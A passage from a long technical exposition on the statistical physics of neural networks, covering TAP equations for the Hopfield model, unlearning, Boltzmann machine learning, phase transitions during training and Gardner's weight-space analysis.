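Physicists call the subtracted part the Onsager reaction term. It is negligible in a ferromagnet with couplings of 1/N, because the squared couplings add up to only 1/N. But without it, the spins in the SK model would freeze at T = 2 instead of T = 1.

### Loops of couplings

To find the reaction term for the Hopfield model, Nakanishi and Takayama used a method that Plefka had applied to the SK model in 1982. Multiply all the couplings by a number a, and give each neuron an external field that keeps its average at $M_i$. At a = 0 the neurons are independent, and only their entropy contributes to the free energy. Expanding in powers of a and then setting a = 1 restores the full couplings. The result begins

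$$F = -T\sum_i S(M_i) - \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}M_iM_j - \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}^2 v_i v_j - \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i<j<k} J_{ij}J_{jk}J_{ki}\, v_i v_j v_k - \cdots$$

where $v_i = 1-M_i^2$ and S is the entropy function from the theory of a few patterns. The second and third terms are the energy of the averages and the correction for pairs, and the fourth contains one product for every triangle of neurons. The calculation also produces many other terms. Nakanishi and Takayama worked it out to fourth order with a computer algebra program and kept only the terms that grow in proportion to N.

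For the SK model, the series effectively ends with the pair terms. Its couplings are independent, so their products around triangles have random signs and nearly cancel. Hebbian couplings are also random, but not independent. Apart from the factor 1/N, a single pattern contributes $\xi_i\xi_j$, $\xi_j\xi_k$ and $\xi_k\xi_i$ to the three sides of a triangle, and their product is always +1. Products that mix different patterns average to zero. Each of the p patterns therefore adds $1/N^3$ to the average product of the three couplings, for a total of $\alpha/N^2$.

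This average is far smaller than the typical size of the product in one triangle, but a network with 1,000 neurons and 250 patterns has about 166 million triangles, and on average their products add up to about 42. In an SK magnet with couplings of the same strength, the sum would typically be about 0.05, either positive or negative.

Longer loops behave in the same way. The average product round a loop of n neurons is $\alpha/N^{n-1}$, while the number of such loops through a given neuron grows as $N^{n-1}$, so every length contributes. An echo that travels round a loop of n neurons passes through n - 1 neighbours, each of which multiplies it by C on average. The total is

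$$\alpha\left(C + C^2 + C^3 + \cdots\right) = \frac{\alpha C}{1-C}$$

and the TAP equations for the Hopfield model are

$$M_i = \tanh\left[\frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij} M_j - \frac{\alpha C}{1-C} M_i\right)\right]$$

Since $C = (1-q)/T$, the factor multiplying $M_i$ is $\alpha\beta(1-q)/[1-\beta(1-q)]$, where $\beta = 1/T$. Its denominator, $1 - C$, also appeared in the replica equations, where it measured how strongly the network amplifies interference between patterns.

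### The spectrum of the Hebbian couplings

Near the freezing temperature the averages $M_i$ are small, so the hyperbolic tangent is almost linear. Whether a nonzero solution exists then depends on the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix. When the averages form an eigenvector of this matrix, the couplings produce a field on each neuron equal to its average times the eigenvalue.

If a network stored only a few random patterns, each pattern would be nearly an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1. With p proportional to N, the chance overlaps between patterns spread these eigenvalues out. For α below 1, Nakanishi and Takayama found that a fraction α of the eigenvalues lies between $1-2\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $1+2\sqrt{\alpha}$, with density

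$$\rho_0(\lambda) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda-1+2\sqrt{\alpha})(1+2\sqrt{\alpha}-\lambda)}}{\lambda+\alpha}$$

All the others equal -α. They correspond to sets of neuron averages that have no overlap with any pattern. The full Hebb rule would produce no field for such a set. But the model leaves out each neuron's coupling to itself, which would be α, and this lowers every eigenvalue by α. This group disappears when α exceeds 1.

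At α = 0.25, three quarters of the eigenvalues equal -0.25 and the rest lie between 0 and 2. The SK model's couplings are independent, so its eigenvalues instead follow a single semicircle distribution from -2 to 2.

### Where the neurons freeze

With small averages, q is close to zero and C is close to 1/T. The TAP equations reduce to

$$T M_i = \sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}M_j - \frac{\alpha}{T-1} M_i$$

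A small nonzero solution must be an eigenvector of the couplings. As the network cools from high temperature, the one with the largest eigenvalue is the first to satisfy the equation, which gives

$$T + \frac{\alpha}{T-1} = 1 + 2\sqrt{\alpha}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left(T - 1 - \sqrt{\alpha}\right)^2 = 0$$

The neurons freeze at $T_{SG} = 1+\sqrt{\alpha}$, the spin-glass temperature that Amit and colleagues had obtained with replicas.

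At α = 0.25 the largest eigenvalue is 2 and the transition is at T = 1.5. The reaction term is 0.5 there, and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Leaving out some or all of the echoes gives a temperature that is too high:

| Echoes subtracted | Freezing temperature at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Pairs only | 1.87 |
| Pairs and triangles | 1.78 |
| Loops of every length | 1.50 |

Borrowing the pair correction from the SK model would therefore remove only about a quarter of the error.

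The equation has a double root, which means that the left side touches 2 at T = 1.5 without crossing it. It equals 2.02 at T = 1.6 and 2.03 at T = 1.4. The cause is the series of loops, which determines the spectrum as well as the echo. Let G be the average diagonal element of the matrix $(\lambda - J)^{-1}$. Nakanishi and Takayama found that outside the spectrum it satisfies

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{G} + \frac{\alpha G}{1-G}$$

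Setting G = 1/T turns the right side into T + α/(T - 1). The minimum of this expression for T above 1 occurs at the freezing temperature and equals the upper edge of the spectrum.

Taken literally, the linear equation would make the unfrozen state stable again below T = 1.5. The SK equations have the same defect. According to *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2007), the TAP free energy makes sense only where its corrections are well defined, which rules out the unfrozen SK state below T = 1. Plefka (2002), in *Modified TAP equations for the SK spin glass*, traced the breakdown to an inconsistent value for a spin's response to a push on itself. The Hopfield equations show the same inconsistency. At T = 1.3 and α = 0.25, an unfrozen neuron must respond with strength 1/1.3, or 0.77, but inverting the linear equations gives an average of only 0.55. Above T = 1.5 the two values agree.

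### How the network responds near the transition

The response of neuron i to a small field on neuron j is an element $\chi_{ij}$ of the susceptibility matrix. Most of these responses are tiny and have random signs, so their sum shows little. Nakanishi and Takayama used the spin-glass susceptibility, which adds up their squares:

$$\chi_{SG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\chi_{ij}^2$$

Above the transition, their formulas give the following values at α = 0.25:

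| Temperature | Response of a neuron to itself | Largest response of the network | Spin-glass susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1.6 | 0.63 | 60 | 1.3 |
| 1.51 | 0.66 | 5,100 | 11 |
| 1.501 | 0.67 | 501,000 | 111 |

The third column is the response to a field shaped like the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. It grows as $1/(T-T_{SG})^2$. The spin-glass susceptibility grows only as $1/(T-T_{SG})$, because few eigenvalues lie close to the edge of the spectrum. A single neuron's response to its own field barely changes, so measuring one neuron at a time would miss the transition.

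The replica method gives the same power law, and the SK model also has a double root at its transition. Nakanishi and Takayama concluded that the transition is almost identical to that of the SK model, with replica symmetry breaking below the transition temperature. The correlations between Hebbian couplings change this temperature but not the type of transition.

At zero temperature, the loop terms in their free energy give the same negative entropy that Amit and colleagues had found. They expected the correct spin-glass solution to avoid this, as Thouless, Anderson and Palmer had argued for the SK model. If 1 - q shrinks faster than T on cooling, C goes to zero and so does the entropy.

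The free energy also holds for the retrieval phase, but Nakanishi and Takayama left solving it in that phase for later work. They objected to a heuristic argument by Geszti, who derived the replica equations for m, q and r even though he started from the naive equations, which have no reaction term. In their view, the argument ignored terms too large to neglect.

### A disagreement of exactly α

The equations in the 1987 textbook have the same form, but their reaction term is α/(1 - C) instead of αC/(1 - C). Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro derived them with the cavity method, which compares a system with one that has an extra spin or pattern. Nakanishi and Takayama reported that these equations do not reproduce the known freezing temperature, and suspected that the error was in the step that adds a pattern.

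The objection holds if the neurons are not coupled to themselves. At α = 0.25 the freezing condition becomes T + 0.25T/(T - 1) = 2, which has no solution above T = 1. In 2000 Shamir and Sompolinsky sided with the objectors. Their paper, *Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations for neural networks*, described the earlier cavity result as inconsistent with both perturbation theory and replicas, and gave a new cavity derivation that agreed with the expansion.

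The two reaction terms differ by a simple amount:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-C} - \frac{\alpha C}{1-C} = \alpha$$

The Hebb rule would give a neuron exactly this coupling to itself, since $J_{ii} = p/N = \alpha$. An energy written in terms of pattern overlaps includes these self-couplings, but they add only a constant because $s_i^2 = 1$, so they do not affect the neurons. In the TAP equations, however, they add $\alpha M_i$ to the sum over neurons, and the reaction term has to subtract it.

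In *Mean-field message-passing equations in the Hopfield model and its generalizations*, Mézard (2017) wrote the equations with and without self-couplings and showed that the two versions agree. He suggested that the earlier criticism probably came from a misunderstanding about the diagonal terms. Including self-couplings raises the largest eigenvalue at α = 0.25 from 2 to 2.25. It also raises the reaction term at T = 1.5 to 0.75, and 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, so the freezing temperature is the same.

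Mézard was defending his own textbook, but anyone can check the algebra, and it resolves the disagreement completely. In *High-temperature Expansions and Message Passing Algorithms* (2019), Maillard, Foini and colleagues, including Mézard, repeated Plefka's expansion for a much broader class of couplings and recovered Nakanishi and Takayama's equation. They too traced the separate term -α to the missing diagonal. In a paper on a Hopfield model with three-neuron interactions, Ichiki and Shiino cite another derivation by signal-to-noise analysis, which needs no energy function.

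Fan, Li and Sen (2022) independently confirmed the equations in *TAP equations for orthogonally invariant spin glasses at high temperature*, proving them for a class of models that includes the SK model and a Hopfield model with Gaussian patterns. Earlier proofs for the SK model had relied on its independent couplings. In the paper's general formula, adding a constant to every self-coupling raises the reaction term by the same constant, so the choice of convention cannot matter. The theorem requires a sufficiently high temperature but doesn't specify how high, so it may not apply all the way down to the transition.

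### From equations to an algorithm

The reaction term depends on how the couplings arose, which may be unknown. Opper and Winther, in *Tractable approximations for probabilistic models*, proposed calculating it from the given couplings. They chose the reaction terms so that each variable's fluctuations matched its response to a small field. They tested this on a single-layer network trained on 104 sonar recordings, treating the network's weights as the unknown variables, and estimated how many recordings it would misclassify if each were left out of training in turn. Their method gave 33, the same as an explicit calculation. The standard TAP equations, which assume independent inputs, gave 41.

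Mézard instead rewrote the Hopfield model as a network with two layers, with a variable for each neuron in one and a variable for each pattern in the other. The connections between the layers are the pattern entries, which are independent, so the loops that complicate the original couplings need no separate treatment. A neuron's echo now returns through the p pattern variables. Each has a response of 1/(1 - C) and contributes 1/N times that, so the total is the textbook's α/(1 - C).

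In belief propagation, every neuron sends each pattern variable a message describing the neuron's state in the absence of that pattern, and every pattern variable sends similar messages back. With 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns, this makes 200,000 messages. Each sender's messages differ only slightly from one receiver to the next, so Mézard could replace them with one number per neuron and one per pattern. He then eliminated the pattern variables, which left the TAP equations.

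This reduction matters most in the retrieval phase, which Nakanishi and Takayama had left open. The simplified belief-propagation equations take a different form for each recalled pattern, so a user who doesn't know which pattern to expect would have to run a separate version for each, whereas a single set of TAP equations covers them all. Mézard also averaged the messages over random patterns and recovered the replica equations of Amit and colleagues, with and without a recalled pattern.

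To turn the equations into an algorithm, one has to decide which values to use at each step. An echo takes time to return, so the reaction term must contain an older state of the neuron. With $h_i^t$ for the field on neuron i at step t and $M_i^t = \tanh(h_i^t/T)$, Mézard's rule is equivalent to

$$h_i^{t+1} = \frac{1}{1-C_t}\left[\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}M_j^t - C_t h_i^t - \frac{\alpha C_t}{1-C_{t-1}}M_i^{t-1}\right]$$

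If the fields stop changing, they satisfy the TAP equations.

Mézard tested the rule on 1,000 neurons with 40 to 120 patterns, starting from states that partly matched one pattern. When the iteration converged, it usually took only 10 to 20 steps. The naive equations and the SK version of the TAP equations were better at recalling patterns, reaching an overlap above 0.95 from poorer cues. Mézard thought this was probably because their solutions lie closer to the stored pattern than the correct averages do. The full equations have the advantage of giving each neuron's true average in a large network.

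Mézard then considered patterns built by combining shared, more elementary features. The reaction term changed again, and the derivation needed a third layer of variables for the features. He hoped this might help explain why networks with many layers work well on real data, but the extra layer comes from rewriting a model with known patterns, not from a network learning it.

### Neuron averages and weights

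The 1997 paper contains no result about training, because Nakanishi and Takayama fix the patterns, and therefore all the weights, before the calculation begins. Researchers study loss landscapes with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, but the Hessian in this paper contains the derivatives of the free energy with respect to the neuron averages $M_i$. For 1,000 neurons it has 1,000 rows, whereas the Hessian of a training error would have a row for each of the 499,500 independent weights. When the smallest eigenvalue of the free-energy Hessian reaches zero at $T_{SG}$, the neurons become extremely sensitive to small fields. This doesn't imply that a learning algorithm would find a flat direction among the weights.

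Mézard likewise did not address the full problem of learning, although he noted that many unsupervised learning methods need accurate neuron averages at every step. *Deterministic and generalized framework for unsupervised learning with restricted boltzmann machines* (2018) later used TAP equations to train restricted Boltzmann machines. The equations supply the averages for the current weights, and a separate learning rule changes the weights.

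## Learning as a change of couplings, from 1983

The Hebb rule is a kind of learning, but hardly training in the modern sense, because it adds each pattern's contribution once and stops. It doesn't check whether the network can recall a pattern, so badly recalled patterns get no extra weight, and there is no error that falls from one step to the next. *Dense Hebbian neural networks* (2022) gives this as the reason the Hopfield model "has little to share with machine learning".

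Other rules from the 1980s adjust the network's couplings using the states its neurons settle into. The energy is still a function of the neuron states.

### Unlearning

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, noticed that a network does not reach all its memories equally easily. When they started it from random states, some memories attracted three times as many runs as others, and some runs ended in spurious states. Their remedy was to let the network settle from a random start and then weaken whatever state f it had reached:

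$$J_{ij} \leftarrow J_{ij} - \frac{\varepsilon}{N} f_i f_j$$

This is the Hebb rule with the sign reversed and a small factor ε. At ε = 0.01, the value they used, a hundred visits to a state subtract as much as learning one pattern adds. The rule can be applied without knowing whether f is a memory.

One such step raises the energy of a state that has overlap m with f by about $\varepsilon N m^2/2$. The energy of f itself rises most, and that of states with little overlap barely changes. Random starts usually end most often in deep valleys, so repeated steps raise those valleys most, and the memories become more equally easy to reach. In a network of 32 neurons with five memories, the ratio between how often random starts reached the easiest memory and the hardest fell from 3 to 1.4.

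Unlearning also made spurious states harder to reach. Hopfield and colleagues illustrated such a state with three memories: a white-haired Walter, a black-haired Walter and a grey-haired Harold, where grey resembles black and white equally. The network can then produce a grey-haired Walter, because two of the three memories share the name Walter, while their black and white hair cancel out and leave Harold's grey. In their 16-neuron version, this state is exactly the majority mixture of the three patterns.

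They wrote that only a detailed analysis shows why spurious states are so sensitive to unlearning. For this mixture of three patterns, the fields on the neurons explain much of this sensitivity. With few patterns and many neurons, the field holding each neuron in place has a strength of 1 in a stored pattern, but only 1/2 for three quarters of the neurons in the mixture. Each time the network unlearns a state, the fields that support it fall by ε, so unlearning the mixture fifty times at ε = 0.01 is enough to destabilise it. This weakens the fields in the three patterns by at most 1/4, because each pattern has an overlap of only 1/2 with the mixture.

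According to *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks*, random starts also tend to lead to mixtures and other spurious states, which would concentrate the unlearning on those states. That cannot explain the effect at light load, because 85% of random starts in Hopfield's 1982 simulations ended in a memory or its reverse.

Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison had independently proposed that dreaming serves to unlearn unwanted associations, and later papers often call each round of unlearning a dream. Too many dreams also destroy the memories. *Eigenvector Dreaming* (2023) measured the weakest field supporting any neuron in any stored pattern. At loads below about 0.59 patterns per neuron, enough dreams make this field positive, so the network recalls every pattern without error. More dreams strengthen the field up to a peak, after which it declines and errors return.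 The Hebb rule alone allows perfect recall only at loads that shrink to zero as the network grows.

The unlearning rule has no stopping criterion, so someone has to decide when to stop. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) combined unlearning with reinforcement of the true memories, with total dreaming time as the only new parameter. A few cycles gave most of the benefit.

### A version that replicas can solve

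The original procedure is hard to analyse because every dream depends on the couplings left by earlier ones. In 1996 Nokura replaced the sequence of dreams with a single subtraction. The network runs at a high temperature, 1/γ, where it does not settle in any memory, and the couplings fall by ε times the correlation between each pair of neurons. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, approximated these correlations by a matrix formula and solved the resulting model with the replica method:

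$$J' = J - \varepsilon\,(I - \gamma J)^{-1}$$

Expanding the inverse gives $I + \gamma J + \gamma^2 J^2 + \cdots$. The first term affects only each neuron's coupling to itself, which the model omits, and the second only weakens the Hebbian couplings. The $J^2$ term is the first to change their structure. For small γ and the best choice of ε, the couplings become proportional to $(2+\alpha)J - J^2$, which multiplies each eigenvalue λ of the Hebbian matrix by $2+\alpha-\lambda$. At a load of 0.2, an eigenvalue of 1 becomes 1.2, but the largest falls from 1.89 to 0.58. The large eigenvalues belong to combinations of patterns that happen to resemble one another, so unlearning suppresses those combinations. Takeuchi and colleagues caution that the eigenvalues alone do not determine the capacity, since the recalled pattern needs separate treatment.

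Nokura's estimate of signal and noise shows the benefit for one pattern. With ε = 0.5, γ = 0.4 and a load of 0.2:

| | Hebb rule | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the recalled pattern | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Noise from the other patterns | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Signal divided by noise | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Neurons wrong after one update | 1.3% | 0.09% |

The signal falls by a third, but the noise falls by more than half.

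For the same ε and γ, the replica calculation gives a capacity of about 0.272, roughly twice the standard model's 0.138. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Takeuchi and colleagues describe 0.272 as an equilibrium transition, which in the standard model occurs at 0.051. The best combinations of ε and γ raise the calculated capacity to about 0.4, but they lie in a narrow crescent, so a poor choice loses much of the gain. Unlearning also shrinks the spin-glass region of the phase diagram.

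They simulated networks of 1,000 to 5,000 neurons with 50 sets of patterns for each setting. Every run started from a stored pattern, updated all neurons together without noise, and lasted at most 100 steps. The final overlaps agreed well with the theory where recall was nearly perfect. At lower overlaps, many runs had not settled when they ended. These simulations test whether the network stays near a stored pattern, not whether it can recover the pattern from a damaged cue or whether the pattern has the lowest free energy.

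The capacity of 0.272 rests on two approximations. The calculation assumes that all replicas are equivalent, which fails at very low temperature, so the true value may differ. It also uses the naive mean-field matrix formula for the correlations, which omits the echo that the TAP equations subtract. At γ = 0.4 and a load of 0.272, including the echo would lower the strongest correlations by a little over a quarter. The prediction therefore applies to couplings built from the formula, and a network whose couplings were built from its measured correlations could have a different capacity.

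### The Boltzmann machine

Unlearning lacks a stopping rule because it never compares the network with what it should have learned. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) supplied that comparison. A Boltzmann machine resembles Hopfield's network, with symmetric couplings and noisy neurons, but when it runs freely it has to produce examples with the same probabilities as the data, rather than recall fixed patterns. It also has to escape from local minima, which Hopfield's network uses as memories.

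Its neurons are either visible or hidden. During training, the data fix the states of the visible neurons, which Ackley and colleagues call clamping. The hidden neurons are always free, and they can represent regularities that pairs of visible neurons cannot. Suppose, for example, that the data always turn on an even number of three visible neurons. The four allowed states, none on or any two on, are equally common, so each neuron is on half the time and each pair agrees half the time. Independent fair coin tosses would give the same averages, so a network of only these three neurons would learn nothing and produce all eight states equally often.

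Hidden neurons can help by adding parameters. Ten visible neurons have 1,024 possible states, but only 45 couplings and 10 biases, which set how readily each neuron turns on. Adding ten hidden neurons raises the total to 210 parameters. That is still too few to represent an arbitrary set of probabilities for the 1,024 states, but it may be enough if the data have regularities.

The learning rule follows from the Boltzmann distribution. Let v be the visible states and h the hidden ones, and set T = 1. The probability that the free-running network shows v is

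$$P(v) = \frac{\sum_h e^{-H(v,h)}}{Z}, \qquad \ln P(v) = \ln\sum_h e^{-H(v,h)} - \ln Z$$

The energy contains the coupling $J_{ij}$ only in the term $-J_{ij}s_is_j$. Differentiating the first logarithm with respect to $J_{ij}$ therefore gives the average of $s_is_j$ over the hidden states while v is clamped. Differentiating $\ln Z$ gives the same average with every neuron free. Averaging over the data and moving the coupling a small step η uphill gives

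$$\Delta J_{ij} = \eta\left(\langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\rm data} - \langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\rm free}\right)$$

Ackley and colleagues used neurons with values 0 and 1, so their version compares the probabilities that both neurons are on.

Suppose a machine has two visible neurons and no hidden ones, and the two neurons agree in 80% of the examples. Their correlation in the data is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6. Their free correlation, measured when the network runs without data, is tanh J, where J is the coupling between them. If J starts at zero, the free correlation is also zero, so learning raises J until the two correlations match at J = 0.69. The neurons then agree 80% of the time in the free-running network too. A Hebb rule applied to the same stream of examples would keep raising the coupling forever.

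The first average is Hebbian learning and the second is unlearning. Nokura's subtraction has the same form as the second term, but it happens only once, at a temperature chosen in advance. In the Boltzmann machine, the two terms cancel when the network reproduces the correlations in the data, which provides the missing stopping rule.

The rule is local because it changes each coupling using only the behaviour of the two neurons it connects. Ackley and colleagues were trying to solve the credit-assignment problem, which is to find which of many weights is at fault when a network with hidden neurons makes an error. The two correlations contain that information, so the network does not have to pass error derivatives backwards through its layers, as *Boltzmann Machines* notes.

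### The cost of the free-running average

The rule moves downhill on a measure of the mismatch between the network's probabilities and those of the data. This measure depends on the couplings, so it defines a loss landscape. Ackley and colleagues showed that the landscape has no poor local minima when the network has no hidden neurons. The landscape's curvature then comes from $\ln Z$ and equals the variance of the products $s_is_j$ in the free-running network, so it is never negative. Hidden neurons can create local minima, which correspond to different ways of using those neurons.

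However smooth the loss landscape is, each training step requires an average over the network's *energy* landscape. The usual method is to let the neurons flip until they reach equilibrium and then record their states. If the couplings produce many valleys separated by high barriers, as in a spin glass, reaching equilibrium can take far too long.

In the eight-neuron network with two patterns, the two halves have no couplings between them. This is correct if both patterns are equally common in the data, because neurons in different halves are then uncorrelated. But if the free-running network gets stuck in the first pattern at low temperature, the measured correlation is near 1 for all 16 pairs that join the halves, and the rule subtracts from their couplings even though they were already correct. The error arises because the stuck neurons give a wrong gradient, not because the training is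 trapped in the loss landscape.

Ackley and colleagues proposed starting each run at a high temperature and cooling it slowly, so that the network finds broad regions of low energy before it settles on details. They acknowledged that this fails when the best minimum is deep, narrow and isolated, and called their algorithm "very slow".

Later methods reduced the computation needed to estimate the averages. Hinton, in *Deterministic Boltzmann Learning Performs Steepest Descent in Weight-Space*, showed that a deterministic version of the machine, which learns much faster, descends the same function as the original except at rare discontinuities. Salakhutdinov and Hinton, in *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines*, addressed machines with many hidden layers. For the data average, they used an approximation that tends to focus on one valley, which may be enough when an example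 is clamped. The free-running average has to cover all the valleys, so for that they used persistent chains, which continue from their last state after each change of the weights instead of starting again.

The most common solution was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which keeps only the connections between the visible and hidden layers. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) explains that researchers introduced it because the general machine required too much computation. When the visible neurons are clamped, the hidden ones are independent of one another, so their averages follow from a simple formula. The free-running average is still hard to compute, because the number of terms in the exact calculation doubles with each neuron added to the smaller layer, reaching about $10^{30}$ for a layer of 100.

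### Hopfield's network as a restricted machine

A restricted machine may seem far from a Hopfield network, where every neuron connects to every other. Barra, Bernacchia and colleagues (2011), in *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, showed that the two give the same probabilities if the hidden units take continuous values. The restricted machine is the two-layer network from which Mézard derived the TAP equations, with one hidden unit $z_\mu$ for each pattern:

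$$H(s,z) = \sum_\mu \left(\frac{z_\mu^2}{2} - a_\mu z_\mu\right), \qquad a_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i = \sqrt{N}\, m_\mu$$

Completing the square turns each bracket into

$$\frac{z_\mu^2}{2} - a_\mu z_\mu = \frac{(z_\mu-a_\mu)^2}{2} - \frac{a_\mu^2}{2}$$

With the neurons fixed, each hidden unit therefore follows a Gaussian distribution centred on $a_\mu$. Integrating this Gaussian gives the same constant for every state of the neurons, because $a_\mu$ only shifts its centre. The remaining energy is $-\sum_\mu a_\mu^2/2 = -\frac{N}{2}\sum_\mu m_\mu^2$, which is Hopfield's energy up to a constant.

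The hidden units replace the direct couplings, so for 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns, a computer stores 100,000 weights instead of 499,500 couplings. Barra and colleagues simulated the two-layer version with 1,000 visible neurons and 50 to 200 hidden units. The network retained a pattern with up to about 60 hidden units at T = 0.5 and about 140 at T = 0.1, as the Hopfield theory predicts.

They inferred that a restricted machine should have at most 0.14 hidden units per visible neuron to avoid overfitting. The equivalence does not justify this inference, because the limit of 0.14 holds for random weights and for recalling the weights of one hidden unit at a time. Training produces nonrandom weights, and a trained machine can use many hidden units together. Gaussian hidden units create only pair couplings between visible neurons, so they cannot learn the rule that an even number of neurons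 must be on. Machines with binary hidden units can learn it, but the equivalence does not cover them.

It is still useful for linking the two kinds of learning. *Supervised Hebbian learning* (2022) gave the Hopfield network labelled examples of each pattern instead of the pattern itself, and proved that for unstructured data the resulting network is equivalent to a restricted Boltzmann machine. The review *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (2020) describes how a Hopfield model in this two-layer form found patterns that extend over a whole protein.

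### Phase transitions during training

A machine's couplings usually start near zero, where its neurons are nearly independent, and grow during training. Training therefore moves the machine through a phase diagram, as cooling does a magnet. Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, calculated this path for a machine with one Gaussian hidden unit. Their data came from a magnet below its transition temperature with a single pattern ξ, so the examples cluster around ξ and its reverse.

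At first the weights are too small to create any correlations in the free-running network, so only the data term acts. The part of the weights that lies along ξ grows as $e^{m^2t}$, where t is training time and m is the overlap of the data with the pattern, while the other parts stay unchanged. When the mean square of the weights reaches 1, the network's response to a small field along ξ diverges, and its probability distribution splits into two clusters. This is the transition of the simple ferromagnet, with the mean square weight corresponding to 1/T. From then on the free-running term slows the growth. For data at T = 0.5, the weights settle at a mean square of 2, the inverse temperature of the data.

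With two correlated patterns, the machine learns in stages. Suppose the patterns agree on three quarters of the neurons and the data contain almost no noise. The part the patterns share grows at a rate of 0.75, and the part that distinguishes them grows at 0.25. After the first transition, the machine produces two clusters, one merging the two patterns and the other merging their reverses. Each cluster splits in two after about three times as much training as the first transition took. More patterns produce a longer cascade. The machine learns the data's principal components, the directions in which the examples vary most, before it learns the patterns themselves.

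Bachtis and colleagues then trained machines with many binary hidden units on human genomes, handwritten digits and photographs of faces. They tracked the singular values of the weight matrix, each of which measures how strongly the weights link a pattern of visible neurons to a pattern of hidden neurons. In their theory, the first transition occurs at a singular value of 4. The fitted values were 4 for the faces, 4.45 for the digits and 5.25 for the genomes. They had expected values slightly above 4, because the theory leaves out the biases.

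When the model was trained on the genome data, its generated samples split first into two groups and then again along a second direction. These groups reflect the continents people in the data came from. To check that these were true transitions and not gradual changes, the team rescaled the digit images to several sizes. The peak in the response grew with the number of pixels, and near the transition it followed the ferromagnet's formula with only the critical point adjusted. The evidence is strongest for this first transition. Later ones looked similar and occurred at singular values near 4, but the calculation for real data does not cover them. The weights also matched the principal components only temporarily, because further training produced better ways to encode the data.

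Sampling slows near each transition because the time the neurons need to reach equilibrium grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical point. The measured times followed this law. The gradient is therefore least reliable when the machine is learning a new feature. In work the team cites, researchers set the first few features by another method, which skips the early transitions and improves the results on clustered data.

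None of these transitions is a spin-glass transition, because a machine that has learned a few strong features resembles a Hopfield network with a few patterns, and therefore a ferromagnet. Frustration can slow sampling, but sampling from these machines becomes slow even without it.

### Learning from resting states

Another way to avoid slow sampling is to learn from single resting states instead of from equilibrium, as unlearning did. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) lets a network settle under the influence of an input and the desired output, then reinforces the state it settles into. Each weight update uses only local information. The couplings need not be symmetric, so the network has no Hamiltonian.

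The method works only if the network comes to rest, and networks with random asymmetric couplings usually don't. Scardecchia therefore added a coupling from each neuron to itself, which favours keeping the neuron's current value. In a replica calculation for random couplings, weak self-coupling left the resting states isolated or in extremely narrow clusters. Above a critical strength, large dense clusters also appear, and at a still higher strength, which depends on the network's size, simple one-at-a-time updates can reach them. The networks learned to classify a harder version of the handwritten digits, and their accuracy depended strongly on the self-coupling. This fits the idea that learning needs resting states the neurons can reach, though the calculation describes the random couplings before training, not those that training produces.

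## Gardner's reversal: weights as the spins, from 1988

Unlearning and the Boltzmann machine change a network's weights according to the states its neurons settle into. Elizabeth Gardner, a physicist at the University of Edinburgh, studied the weights without considering how the neurons settle. In papers from 1987 and 1988, one with Bernard Derrida, Gardner fixed a list of random patterns and asked what fraction of all possible weights would store them all. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, describes this as a kind of spin glass in which the weights vary and the patterns are the quenched disorder. The energy of this spin glass is a training error, which makes its energy landscape a loss landscape.

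### One neuron at a time

A network stores a pattern if each neuron's state in that pattern has the same sign as its field. Gardner allowed the weight from neuron i to neuron j to differ from the weight from j to i. One can then choose each neuron's incoming weights independently, so the problem splits into N separate problems, one for each neuron. A single neuron with N inputs and N weights is a perceptron, the simplest feedforward network.

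Multiply each input in pattern μ by the output the neuron should give, and call the product $\eta_j^\mu$. The stability of the pattern is

$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_j J_j\,\eta_j^\mu, \qquad \sum_j J_j^2 = N$$

The neuron's output is correct if the stability is positive. Without the condition on the length of the weight vector, multiplying all the weights by ten would raise every positive stability. Gardner required each stability to be at least κ, a safety margin. Mézard cites several studies in which larger stabilities let a network recall its patterns from poorer cues.

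The energy of a set of weights is the number of patterns that miss the margin:

$$E(J) = \sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \theta(\kappa - \Delta_\mu)$$

where θ is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The lowest energy is the smallest number of badly stored patterns that any weights can achieve. If it is zero, the entropy at zero temperature measures how many weights store everything.

### The volume of solutions

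All weight vectors of the required length form a sphere in N dimensions. At κ = 0, each pattern cuts this sphere in half through its centre and rules out one of the halves. Gardner calculated the fraction of the sphere that survives all p cuts:

$$V = \frac{\int_{\rm sphere} \prod_\mu \theta(\Delta_\mu-\kappa)\,dJ}{\int_{\rm sphere} dJ}$$

With two weights and real-valued inputs, the sphere is a circle. Each pattern adds a line through the centre, so p patterns divide the circle into 2p arcs. The neuron gives the same list of outputs for all weights in an arc and a different list for each arc. It can therefore produce 2p of the $2^p$ conceivable lists, which is all 4 for two patterns, 8 of 16 for four and 20 of 1,024 for ten.

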